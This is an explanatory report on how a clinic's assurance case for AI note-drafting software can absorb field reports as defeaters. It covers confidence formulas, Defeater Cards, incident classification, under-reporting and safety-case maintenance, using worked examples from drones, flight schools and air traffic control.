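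These numbers are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept informal ratings such as "low" and "high". Even if the 57% were reliable, it would only be the chance that the habit exists, and the clinic still wouldn't know how many notes go unread. The officer can accept a doubt without knowing its likelihood if the worst consequence is trivial. When the consequence is serious, a single report is not enough to show that the risk is below the threshold, so the officer has to investigate.

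*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) classifies a claim or defeater as true, false or "uncertain" instead of assigning it a likelihood. A claim or defeater counts as true or false only if people have strong knowledge about it. Strong knowledge requires enough representative evidence pointing in one direction, a search for contrary evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trustworthy source and a sound method. A nurse may be a trustworthy source, but one remark is not enough representative evidence, so Report A would be uncertain.

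One example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs of a structure. It does as well as experts who look at the same photographs, but nobody knows whether those experts would find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so it is uncertain whether the tool matches a physical inspection.

Hafver and colleagues would not accept any argument while such an uncertainty remains, which is stricter than Assurance 2.0. But they let people assume a claim is true if there is a reliable way to enforce it, or to notice when it fails and respond. The clinic might meet this condition if its software blocked a signature until the clinician had confirmed each drug and diagnosis, provided clinicians didn't learn to click through without reading. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases.

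### Turning doubts into a probability

People can judge an argument sound and still be less sure of some parts than others. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this judgement may depend on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore offer a way to calculate confidence from the evidence upwards. They use the result to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would be worth the cost, but not to replace the test of soundness.

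The simplest calculation is for a claim that needs all its subclaims to be true. Write *d* for the doubt about a subclaim, which is 1 minus the confidence in it. The chance that at least one of three subclaims is false can't be greater than the sum of their doubts, so

confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃)

Suppose the clinic's claim depends on three subclaims: drafts contain few significant errors, clinicians read the drafts, and clinicians who read them find nearly all the errors. The doubts about these subclaims are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, so confidence in the claim is at least 0.90. If the nurse's remark leads the officer to raise the second doubt to 0.20, the lower bound falls to 0.75. Both bounds hold however the subclaims are connected.

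The officer has to choose the 0.20, because no formula derives it from the remark. Strictly, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after people have resolved all the defeaters. While the nurse's doubt is open, the claim is unsupported, and the 0.75 is a rough guide to how much depends on the answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to apply this "sum of doubts" throughout a case, but they no longer recommend it for general use. The result keeps getting lower towards the top of the argument, and it barely reflects how the argument works. With the older calculations, an author could increase the calculated confidence by deleting part of the argument and its evidence.

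The 2025 method has different formulas for different relations between subclaims. Applied to the clinic's numbers, with *c* for confidence, they give:

| Relation between the subclaims | Formula | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true; connections unknown | At least 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| All must be true; independent | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ | 0.903 | 0.760 |
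| Each covers a separate, equal share of the possible problems | (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) / 3 | 0.967 | 0.917 |
| One covers every problem that the others cover | The largest *c* | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Each is an independent check for the same problems | 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ | 0.99997 | 0.99988 |

If each subclaim builds on the one before, the assessor multiplies together the confidence in each subclaim, assuming the earlier ones are true. If the subclaims contribute unequally to the parent claim, the assessor uses a weighted average of the confidence in each. If the step has a sideclaim, the assessor also multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim.

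All three of the clinic's subclaims have to be true, so one of the first two rows applies. Someone who mistook the subclaims for three independent checks would use the last row, and the nurse's remark would then make almost no difference to the result. Choosing the wrong formula can therefore obscure the effect of a report more than estimating the doubt poorly.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate their formulas with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Their arithmetic is right except in the weighted average. The formula for it is correct, but they write 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.865, and that sum is 0.86. They appear to have swapped the last two confidences, since the original order gives 0.865.

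A weighted average can also hide a serious problem that affects few people. Suppose 2% of the clinic's consultations involve an interpreter, and the clinic has 0.50 confidence in the drafts from those consultations and 0.95 in the rest. If it weights the two figures by number of consultations, its overall confidence is 0.941. If Report C then lowers the 0.50 to 0.10, overall confidence falls only to 0.933.

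This is the kind of masking that Graydon and Holloway found in other techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody would judge a subclaim with such low confidence to be true, so the case would fail the soundness test before anyone did the calculation. They also allow weights that reflect risk as well as numbers. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the soundness test, not the calculation, protects patients who have interpreters.

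### Does a defeated doubt add confidence?

If the officer refutes the nurse's doubt, the clinic may have reason to be as confident as it was before the nurse spoke, or more confident.

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, refuting the doubt returns the clinic's case to where it was before. Bloomfield and colleagues say that refuting a defeater leaves the original case "unscathed". If an objection was mistaken, the evidence it attacked is as strong as before, but no stronger. Argumentation theory has a similar rule, called reinstatement, under which people accept an argument once they have rejected every argument that attacks it, and give it the same status as an argument that nobody ever attacked.

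There is also a practical reason to give defeated doubts no credit. If each one raised confidence, authors could strengthen a case by inventing weak doubts and defeating them. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

Eliminative argumentation takes the opposing view, that people gain confidence by eliminating reasons for doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby's probability method comes close to this. They treat doubt as a set of possible situations in which the claim is false, and write that "when we remove x% of doubt, we gain x% in confidence". Suppose the clinic has 0.90 confidence in its claim, and 0.06 of the remaining 0.10 comes from situations in which clinicians sign notes unread. If the officer rules those out, confidence rises to 0.96 by this method. The standard rule for conditional probability gives almost the same answer, 0.90 / 0.94, or about 0.957.

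Both views can be right, because one concerns a claim's status and the other the probability that people give it. Status has no degrees, so a claim that was true before the complaint can only become true again. The probability can rise, but whether the rise is justified depends on how people defeated the doubt.

If the nurse explains that the remark was about another clinic, the officer has learned nothing about this clinic's evenings, and the bound returns from 0.75 to 0.90. But if records from all devices show that clinicians read their evening notes, this new evidence about their habits might lower the second doubt from its original 0.05 to 0.01, which would raise the bound to 0.94. Collecting those records before anyone complained would have raised the bound to the same level.

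The officer should therefore cite the records as evidence in the main argument and give no extra credit for the retired defeater, since that would count the same finding twice. This also removes the incentive to invent doubts, because refuting a weak one without finding anything new earns no credit. The reasoning on both sides is theoretical, and none of these works tests whether giving credit makes people's confidence more accurate.

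A long list of retired defeaters could still sway a reviewer. Bloomfield and colleagues report disagreement about whether defeaters should be part of the final evaluation. Their colleague Natarajan Shankar says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", while others want evidence that the developers considered opposing views. The Assurance 2.0 software can hide or show retired defeaters, so a clinic could let reviewers look for their own doubts before showing them the ones it has already answered.

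## When should a field report count as a defeater?

An Assurance 2.0 case is unfinished while any defeater remains open, so a clinic that recorded every complaint as a defeater would rarely complete its case. But if the clinic required proof before recording a complaint, it would leave out doubts it should investigate.

A sensible rule is to admit a report as a defeater if, were it true, it would weaken a specific part of the argument, and if someone could find out whether it is true. No experiment supports this rule, but it fits how people use defeaters, which is to record a doubt first and investigate it afterwards. There is also no standard procedure to follow. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI field has no standard way to classify incidents, which makes it hard to compare how organisations sort their reports.

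### From a remark to an entry

Suppose Report C reached the clinic as one line in an observer's notes: "The AI can't cope with interpreters." The safety officer would need to do some work on it before it belonged in the assurance case.

The officer first establishes what the observer saw. The observer says that in a consultation on 3 March, the interpreter apologised to the doctor for having had a cough all week, and the draft then listed a week-long cough among the patient's symptoms. The officer writes down the date, the software version, who was in the room and whether the observer read the draft personally. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, quote a draft of the EU's code of practice that commits companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". If the observer isn't sure of the date, the officer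 can mark it as an estimate.

Next, the officer separates the observation from its interpretation. The misplaced cough is an observation. "Can't cope with interpreters" is a generalisation from it, and "because of their accents" would be an explanation. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes one scheme used to classify incidents in this public collection of AI failures. Annotators label each technical detail "known" or "potential", and keep the passage it came from and their reasoning. Paeth and colleagues warn that the cause of an incident may be impossible to establish, because that would mean knowing what would have happened without the AI system. The officer therefore shouldn't wait for an explanation before admitting a report. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the European Commission's template for reporting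 serious incidents similarly requires only a likely cause in the first report and leaves the root cause for the final one.

It can be hard to find the claim that a report bears on. Suppose the doctor noticed the cough and deleted it. The report still counts against the accuracy test, which found few errors in drafts, even though nobody was harmed and the episode supports the claim that clinicians catch errors. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses like this, since Paeth and colleagues define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event". If a report describes a serious harm that no claim in the case covers, the officer shouldn't discard it, because the case may be missing a necessary claim.

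The officer then has to state the doubt in a form that someone could answer. *Defeater Cards* reports that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". "Unless the system fails with interpreters" is not much better. "But the sample left out consultations with an interpreter, in which the system confuses the speakers" can be checked, because the officer can look through the list of recordings and a colleague can compare new recordings with their drafts.

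The last step is to merge duplicate reports. In 2024 the AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, explains that grouping several reports under one incident number preserves different viewpoints, since people often disagree about how to describe an incident fairly. The database's editors call an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that helps the editors link a new report to existing incidents by suggesting which ones it resembles.

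Two reports about the same product can describe different faults. Paeth and colleagues mention accidents with one make of car, some involving sudden braking on a highway and others a misread stop sign. Many reports lack the technical detail to tell such cases apart. A practical test for whether two reports can share a defeater is whether one answer would settle both doubts. A complaint that the software confuses a parent with a child resembles Report C, but it needs its own defeater because a test with interpreters wouldn't settle it.

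None of these steps involves deciding that the observer is right. *Certus* (2025), which describes a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, treats the credibility of a defeater as a matter of degree. Low confidence in a defeater means that the doubt isn't very credible but nobody can entirely rule it out. Such a rating would help the officer decide what to investigate first, but it would be a poor reason to leave a doubt out, because it comes before the investigation.

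### Defeater Cards

Defeater Cards are a standard form for writing down the results of this work. The designers, at Iowa State University, reviewed 46 papers, including some from neighbouring fields such as AI evaluation and requirements engineering. Two of them coded the material independently and agreed on a set of themes. The group then combined these themes with its own experience of writing safety cases to produce 16 criteria for documenting a defeater:

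- Provenance (3 criteria): how people discovered the doubt, what triggered it, and which version of the system it concerns.
- Auditability (2): the contributors' expertise, and a record of what each of them added or challenged.
- Justification and scope (5): the rationale, the assumptions, the severity, the conditions in which the doubt applies, and the component it affects.
- Mitigation (4): the response and its limits, plans for monitoring, the remaining risk, and evidence that the response works.
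- Dialectic reasoning (2): the challenges and replies, and how the decision developed.

The card has a block of metadata, a space for comments and six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. The "what" heading includes a field for the source of the doubt, and the designers' examples of sources include incident reports, expert reviews and software tools. A field report therefore needs no special treatment. The designers want the source recorded because each kind of source has its own biases and gaps, and because it helps a reviewer distinguish something that happened from something an analyst imagined. Under "who", they advise recording people's professional background but not personal identifiers. This would give some protection to a nurse who reports on colleagues, though in a small clinic "evening nurse" may still identify her.

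The first of two case studies concerns a drone that detects other aircraft by combining their position broadcasts with radar and a camera. When the sensors give conflicting readings, the drone can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The designers list simulated trials as the source of this observation, confirmed by flights over the Arizona desert in 2024. Under "why", they explain that the safety argument relied on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies the errors they share.

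This card would still leave a reviewer with questions, even though its own designers filled it in. It gives the problem's frequency as 15% of 100 test missions but also mentions late evasive action in two of eight test flights, without explaining how the figures are related. The card labels the affected claim C3.2, but the accompanying text labels it G1.2, so the reader can't be sure which claim the card refers to.

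The second case study is a circuit built from DNA strands, a technology with possible uses such as targeted drug delivery. The doubt is whether the circuit reliably registers the order in which its inputs arrive. The designers based the card on a published laboratory study and chose the example to show that the form works in a very different field. They have released twelve more cards from seven systems.

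The designers report that reviewers could read and understand the cards, but they ran no user studies. Nobody has yet measured how long the cards take to fill in or whether they lead to better decisions. Each card has about two dozen fields, and the designers acknowledge that filling them all in takes time.

### A card for Report C

The clinic's officer might fill in a card for Report C as follows:

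| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | C-01, version 1, 10 March. Tags: interpreter, speaker confusion. Type: evidence validity. Status: open. |
| What? | *Affects:* the accuracy test. *Doubt:* the sample left out consultations with an interpreter, in which the system confuses the speakers. *Source:* an outside observer's notes on one consultation, with the draft attached. |
| Why? | *Rationale:* the case calls the sample representative, but the list of recordings includes no interpreters. *Assumption:* nothing else about this consultation was unusual, such as the position of the microphone. *Severity:* possibly high, if the system can attribute an interpreter's words about a medicine to the patient. Likelihood unknown. |
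| Who? | A health services researcher made the observation. The safety officer and a staff interpreter reviewed it. They used no automated tools. |
| When? | *Trigger:* the interpreter speaks on their own behalf. *Frequency:* seen once, in the only such consultation the researcher attended. *Phase:* routine use. |
| Where? | *Component:* the software that works out who is speaking. *Context:* interpreter in the room. Nobody has observed a telephone interpreter. |
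| How? | *Response:* switch the system off when an interpreter is present. *Validity:* compare interpreter bookings with the software's log each week. *Limitation:* these patients lose any benefit from the system. *Remaining risk:* relatives who interpret don't appear in the bookings. |
| Comments | The supplier suspects that background noise was the cause. Nobody has tested this. |

The last entry under "how" is probably the most useful. The clinic's narrower claim excludes consultations with an interpreter, but a daughter who translates for her mother is also an interpreter. An officer who had written only "switch it off for interpreters" could easily have missed her. The "why" entry also shows that the microphone's position should be checked first, since the doubt would be different if somebody had put the microphone beside the interpreter.

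### Seven kinds of trouble

Calling Report C an undermining defeater identifies the part of the argument it attacks. The "type" on the card describes what has gone wrong, and its main source is the taxonomy that Gohar and colleagues published in 2025. They looked for published safety arguments that came with defeaters, and found only six, in ten papers. Two of them sorted the defeaters independently, then agreed on seven categories. Their examples concern small drones. The last column below is an inference from what reporters are in a position to see:

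| Category | Example | Do field reports reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Someone argues that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault | Rarely, because few reporters read the argument |
| Contextual | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery | Often, as with Report A |
| Evidence validity | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulence | Often, as with Report C |
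| Requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system | Sometimes, when users miss a function |
| Structural | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no spare | Seldom before something fails |
| Adversarial | Someone jams the communications on purpose | Sometimes, if the effects are visible |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen makes the drone misidentify obstacles | A report may be the first sign |

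Report A is a contextual defeater because Gohar and colleagues put failure to follow procedures, a kind of human error, in that category. Report B is also contextual if clinicians overlooked the discontinued drug, and it is a requirements defeater if nobody required the software to check drafts against the current medication list. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and they haven't tested the taxonomy with users.

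The table also suggests that patients and nurses are unlikely to point out a circular argument or a missing backup, so the clinic's engineers have to look for those themselves, however many reports come in.

### Two methods from medicine

Medical researchers have established methods for weighing single-case reports and people's accounts of their experiences. The two methods below show what a careful reader looks for, although neither is an assurance method.

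Reviewers use GRADE-CERQual to decide how much confidence to place in a finding drawn from several qualitative studies, such as sets of interviews. Lewin, Booth and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, define its four components:

- Methodological limitations: problems in how researchers designed or carried out the studies.
- Coherence: how clearly the finding fits the data.
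- Adequacy: how rich and plentiful the data are.
- Relevance: how far the data apply to the setting in question.

The reviewers rate their concern about each component, from none to serious. They start by assuming high confidence, then use judgement, not a formula, to decide whether their concerns justify lowering it to moderate, low or very low. Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in the second paper of the same series, give the example of a finding that health workers used physical force on women during childbirth. The studies behind it had moderate methodological limitations, but there were 15 of them from 10 countries and the other components raised few concerns, so the reviewers kept their confidence high.

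The clinic can't apply GRADE-CERQual to three complaints. In *The use of GRADE-CERQual in qualitative evidence synthesis*, Wainwright, Zahroh and colleagues (2023) checked 233 reviews that had used the method and found that 97 had seriously misapplied it, for example by rating individual studies instead of findings. Lewin and colleagues had no experience of using it for blogs, online discussions or newspaper reports, which resemble complaints more closely than research interviews do. If the clinic had dozens of detailed accounts, the method's four components would be useful headings for discussing them, but the result wouldn't be a GRADE-CERQual rating.

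The WHO-UMC system is closer to the clinic's problem, because assessors use it for single reports that a drug has harmed a patient. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) developed it with the national centres in the World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme. It has six categories for how likely it is that the drug was the cause. The table applies them to one patient in Report B, with the software in place of the drug and the wrong entry in place of the reaction:

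| Category | Criteria for a drug, in brief | What would put Report B here |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, nothing else explains the event, it responds plausibly when the patient stops the drug, and it is specific and well defined. If necessary, it returns on re-exposure. | Nothing else could have supplied the entry, and the software adds it again when someone replays the recording |
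| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping is reasonable | The medication list was correct, and a note written without the software leaves the drug out |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but something else could explain the event | The medication list was out of date, so the clinician may have copied the drug from it |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible | The same wrong entry was in notes from before the clinic had the software |
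| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining it | The officer has asked for the notes but hasn't seen them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | The complaint is anonymous, with no date or copy of the note |

Assessors usually start with "possible" or "probable", check whether the criteria fit, and then move up or down. Report B starts as "conditional" because the officer has only the patients' accounts. If the clinic has kept the recording and the old version of the software, the officer can replay the recording many times without hurting anyone, whereas doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again.

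The exercise also shows why a causal rating shouldn't decide whether a report is included in the case. The clinic's claim is about what clinicians catch, so the defeater would still stand even if the software were rated an "unlikely" cause.

The system's developers acknowledge that it can't "distinguish valid from invalid cases" or give an accurate figure for how likely the link is. The officer eventually found that the three patients had been reading old printouts and that their signed notes were correct. None of the six categories quite fits that result, because they are for rating the cause of an event, and this event never happened.

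According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a drug safety signal typically takes more than one case report. An assurance case can record a doubt on less evidence, because a defeater only commits the clinic to investigate, whereas a safety signal is a conclusion that UMC communicates to others.

### Reports that never arrive

Careful screening can't correct for reports that nobody makes. In drug safety, for example, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review in which under-reporting reached 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Over six years, Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction.

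The officer can't correct for this by multiplying the number of complaints by 20, because the share that people report isn't constant. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that it may differ between serious and minor reactions and from drug to drug. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* adds that people may report more about new products, or after media attention. The number of complaints also depends on how widely a system is used. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating harm and exposure separately, because otherwise a more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one.

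The best remedy for under-reporting is to check for errors directly. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) estimated under-reporting for two eye medicines by comparing the reactions people reported, per 10,000 daily doses sold, with those found in a study that actively monitored patients, per 10,000 doses used. The clinic could do something similar. Suppose an audit of 200 signed notes finds that four (2%) are missing an allergy. The clinic signs 1,000 notes a week, so about 20 of them would have this error. If patients complain about a missing allergy once a week on average, they report about one error in 20.

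This estimate is rough, because with four errors in 200 notes the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 50 a week. It also doesn't cover other kinds of error, and an auditor can find only errors that are visible in the records.

Even a rough estimate of the reporting rate helps the clinic interpret a lack of complaints. Gohar and colleagues class "no faults so far, so it is healthy" as the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. If each error has an independent 1 in 20 chance of being reported by a patient, a week with 20 errors will pass without a complaint about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so one quiet week means very little. Three quiet weeks would be more reassuring, because the chance of no complaints after 60 errors is about 5%. But this reasoning works only for errors that somebody could notice. Paeth and colleagues point out that some harms are spread over thousands of people and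 may be invisible in any individual case. If the software wrote slightly less detailed notes for older patients, no single patient would have anything to complain about, and only a comparison across many notes would reveal the difference.

People's reports are still needed alongside automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that some harms come to light only if the people affected report them, and that there has been little work on helping members of the public with limited technical knowledge do so.

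A patient who needs an interpreter may be unable to report a mistake in a letter because they can't read it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours reporting systems that are open to the people who use AI products as well as to developers. An open web form in English wouldn't be enough here. The clinic could ask interpreters to report what they notice, and have someone go through the notes with a few of these patients in their own language.

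Opening a reporting channel to more people also creates more work. Reports in the EU's database of drug reactions rose after a change in the law took effect in 2012, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the rise mainly to reports of non-serious reactions from people outside the health professions. Even with a wider channel, some patients will stay silent because they fear a complaint will affect their care.

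### False and coordinated reports

A clinic may also receive more reports than a problem warrants. Staff who dislike the software could agree to complain about it, or dozens of people could repeat one alarming story. McGregor observes that the most heavily reported incidents tend to be more damaging or more sensational, so a large number of reports isn't a reliable sign of a serious problem.

Merging duplicates gives some protection, because it turns 50 copies of one complaint into one defeater. The officer can also ask each person for something checkable, such as the date of a consultation, and record whether they saw the problem themselves. Ten people who each saw a different wrong note provide much stronger evidence than ten people who heard about the same one. The clinic will have to investigate any false report that gets through, but the report won't make the claim false.

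These precautions follow from how defeaters work, but nobody appears to have tested them against a deliberate campaign. They can also discourage honest people from reporting. A nurse who wants to stay anonymous may withhold a date that would identify her shift. The officer could still admit her remark if the clinic can check it another way, such as against the software's log.

### Doubts that developers leave out

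The people who screen the reports often have an interest in the result. In the work on Defeater Cards, "defeater hacking" means leaving out, misclassifying or selecting doubts so that a case looks stronger than it is. Even with a well-designed form, for example, a developer might omit the one doubt that would delay the launch.

Financial reporting gives indirect evidence of what happens when companies decide which risks are worth mentioning. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies had covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society,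 such as damage to the supply of reliable information. They disclosed the relevant risk for the first time after only 5.2% of incidents.

The law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so this doesn't prove dishonesty. But it shows how much a standard of relevance can exclude. A clinic that admits only the doubts it cares about may leave out some that matter to patients.

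The Defeater Cards paper suggests formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and past failures, and third-party assessments. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) has case authors justify the source of their list of doubts, for example by citing a review by qualified people. If the reviewers weren't well qualified, readers have reason to doubt the list too. Bloomfield and Rushby test whether evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite, which they see as an antidote to confirmation bias. All of this takes effort, and Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues caution against making a case disproportionately complex.

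The most practical safeguard is probably to log every field report, including those the officer rejects, with the reason for each rejection. Someone who didn't write the case can then review a random sample of the rejections. If they check 30 and agree with every one, up to about 10% of all the rejections could still be wrong. They also can't check problems that never reached the log, such as one a receptionist talked a patient out of reporting.

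## How does a new report change an existing case?

Once the safety officer has entered a report as a defeater, any higher claims that depend on the one in doubt may need to change too. The clinic may also have to restrict its use of the software, and somebody has to decide when the matter is closed. Few organisations have published accounts of handling reports from daily work this way. The closest precedent comes from a flight school and doesn't involve AI.

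### A flight school's incident reports

*The Safety Case as a Process Driver* (Hobbs, 2024) describes a Canadian flight school that wrote an assurance case for the claim that its processes were adequately safe. The school treated each incident report as a defeater of a claim in the case or of the evidence for that claim. It took corrective action in response to each defeater and kept updating the case as its processes changed.

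The school also used the case to generate much of its safety management system, the procedures by which an organisation controls its risks. This gave staff a reason to keep the argument accurate. Suppose a student reports refuelling an aircraft without connecting the earthing cable. The report casts doubt on the claim that students follow the refuelling checklist. If the school then decides that an instructor must watch each student's first five refuellings, that rule belongs in both the argument and the school's procedures.

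Hobbs found treating incident reports as defeaters particularly useful, and credits the approach with keeping the school's procedures up to date and relevant. This is a practitioner's judgement about one school. Hobbs also wrote the account of defeaters at BlackBerry QNX and is a flight instructor, according to IIoT World's *Chris Hobbs, Software Safety Specialist, BlackBerry QNX*, so the judgement is well informed but comes from someone who already favoured the method. An ordinary incident reporting system also leads to corrective action, so finding out what the assurance case added would require comparing similar schools with and without one. But accidents are probably too rare for a few schools to show a difference.

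The value of safety cases is also disputed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that supporters claim many benefits, while critics raise plausible objections. Some people doubt that safety cases are worth their substantial cost, and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has suggested that they may do harm even if cost is ignored. The flight school's experience doesn't settle this dispute, but it shows that staff can run a case on incident reports, which a worked example can't show.

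### Tracing the damage and repairing it

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid set out a five-step procedure for updating a case drawn in GSN. They concluded from published work and discussions with engineers at Rolls-Royce that many engineers had no systematic way to judge how a change affected a safety argument. The first three steps identify which parts of the argument a change has damaged, and the last two repair them.

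The first step is to recognise that something challenges the case. A change in people's habits is harder to notice than a new regulation or a design change. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety case assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers will respond. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. The argument that relied on the buzzer would then have failed, even though the buzzer would still pass every test. Report A, the nurse's remark about unread notes, describes the same kind of change.

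In the second step, the engineer finds the element of the diagram that the challenge affects and marks it with a cross. Here the cross means only that somebody has challenged the element. In the current GSN standard, it means that the element is defeated, so a clinic that combines this method with the standard should use a different mark for one of these meanings.

The third step is to trace which other parts of the case the report affects. As in Assurance 2.0, a doubt about a claim or a piece of evidence spreads to the claims above it. The engineer also has to check everything below the challenged element and whether that element still fits its context. A doubt about context spreads further, because it affects every claim that cites the context and everything below those claims. If the clinic's top claim applies to "consultations in the clinic's own rooms" and the clinic starts to offer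 video appointments, the officer has to recheck every claim and test in the case.

These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They show which parts of the case could be damaged, and the engineer decides whether they actually are. A question from Hobbs, reported by Diemert (2026) in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, could help with that decision: if everything else were perfect but this claim were false, how much less would we believe the claim above it? The question was originally meant for setting weights in a Bayesian network.

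Kelly and McDermid illustrate the process with a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The safety case claims that the computer always responds in under five seconds. An analysis of the program's code puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the software that performed the analysis. This damages the 2.7-second claim and might damage the five-second claim above it. But the tests still support the five-second claim with a result well within the limit.

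The fourth step is to decide on a repair. The engineer can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find new evidence. In the reactor example, the engineers could accept a weaker argument, leave the repair until they have other changes to make, or write a new argument. Kelly and McDermid think the best option is probably to correct the tool and rerun the analysis. They then check whether this repair could damage anything else and find no new damage, but the repeated analysis still depends on an assumption about how long each computer instruction takes.

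The fifth step is to rebuild the argument, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence. If the new analysis gives 2.9 seconds, the engineers have to correct the 2.7-second claim but can leave the five-second claim as it is. Kelly and McDermid compare the gap between the two figures to a car's "crumple zone", because it absorbs changes before they reach the claims above. A second, independent line of evidence offers similar protection.

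The clinic's case has no such protection, because only the simulated study supports the claim that clinicians find errors. A monthly comparison of signed notes with recordings would add evidence that doesn't depend on how clinicians behave in a study.

Kelly and McDermid also recommend recording any decision that a change does *not* affect part of the case, and the reason for it. The officer could note that Report A doesn't affect the accuracy test, because the assessors compared the drafts with recordings before any clinician had read the drafts. A later reader can see that someone considered the question and can check their reasoning.

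The process relies on an accurate diagram, but Kelly and McDermid point out that one piece of evidence may depend on another without any line to show it. If researchers made the drafts for the clinic's simulated study from the same recordings as the accuracy test, the lack of interpreters in those recordings weakens both, but an officer who followed only the lines would notice the problem in only one of them. Kelly and McDermid also found software vital for anything beyond a trivially simple example. The reactor example shows how the steps fit together, but it doesn't test whether engineers who follow them overlook fewer consequences than those who don't.

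### Planning for evidence that hasn't arrived

Kelly and McDermid start from a challenge that has already appeared. Diemert and colleagues instead want authors to state in the original case how later evidence would change their confidence. Under each defeater, the author lists the evidence that would help answer it, marking as unavailable any that nobody has yet. The author then writes one or more rules, each stating how much confidence a particular combination of evidence would justify.

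They apply this to part of a case for an air traffic control system, drawing on their experience with a system that Raytheon Canada delivered to Nav Canada, which runs Canada's air navigation services. Each aircraft has a code that identifies it to the software. If two aircraft in the same airspace use the same code, the controller's display might show one aircraft's altitude for the other. One claim in the case is that codes are unique except for brief, tolerable periods. One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code that is already in use. The answer to this defeater is that people and software will detect the duplicate and resolve it in time.

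Software tests, simulations and an analysis of historical field data support the claim about detection. But the simulations may not have covered enough operating conditions. The case includes evidence that they were based on real operations, but it doesn't yet include an analysis showing that they cover all the identified hazardous scenarios. Under two rules, confidence on this point is low without that analysis and high with it. Because the analysis is missing, there can't be high confidence that the software detects duplicates or that the case has dealt with arriving aircraft.

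When the analysis becomes available, the second rule applies and the rating at that point rises to high. This doesn't automatically raise confidence in the claims above it. The simulation models may still be unrealistic, and nobody has yet developed the argument that people will resolve a duplicate once they know about it.

Field reports can lower confidence in the same way, if the author writes a rule for how such counter-evidence changes the rating. Diemert and colleagues suggest this but don't work through an example. For Report A, the clinic might have written these rules before it started to use the software:

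- If the log shows that evening notes stay open long enough to read, confidence that clinicians read them is moderate.
- If an audit also finds that significant errors are as rare in evening notes as in daytime ones, confidence is high.
- If a member of staff credibly reports unread notes, confidence is low until the officer has investigated.

The third rule prevents an officer from deciding, after hearing which nurse complained, that the earlier log results were good enough. Someone still has to judge what "credibly" means. Deciding how much remaining doubt a rule should tolerate in its evidence is also hard, and Diemert and colleagues were still working on a formal way to combine different degrees of confidence.

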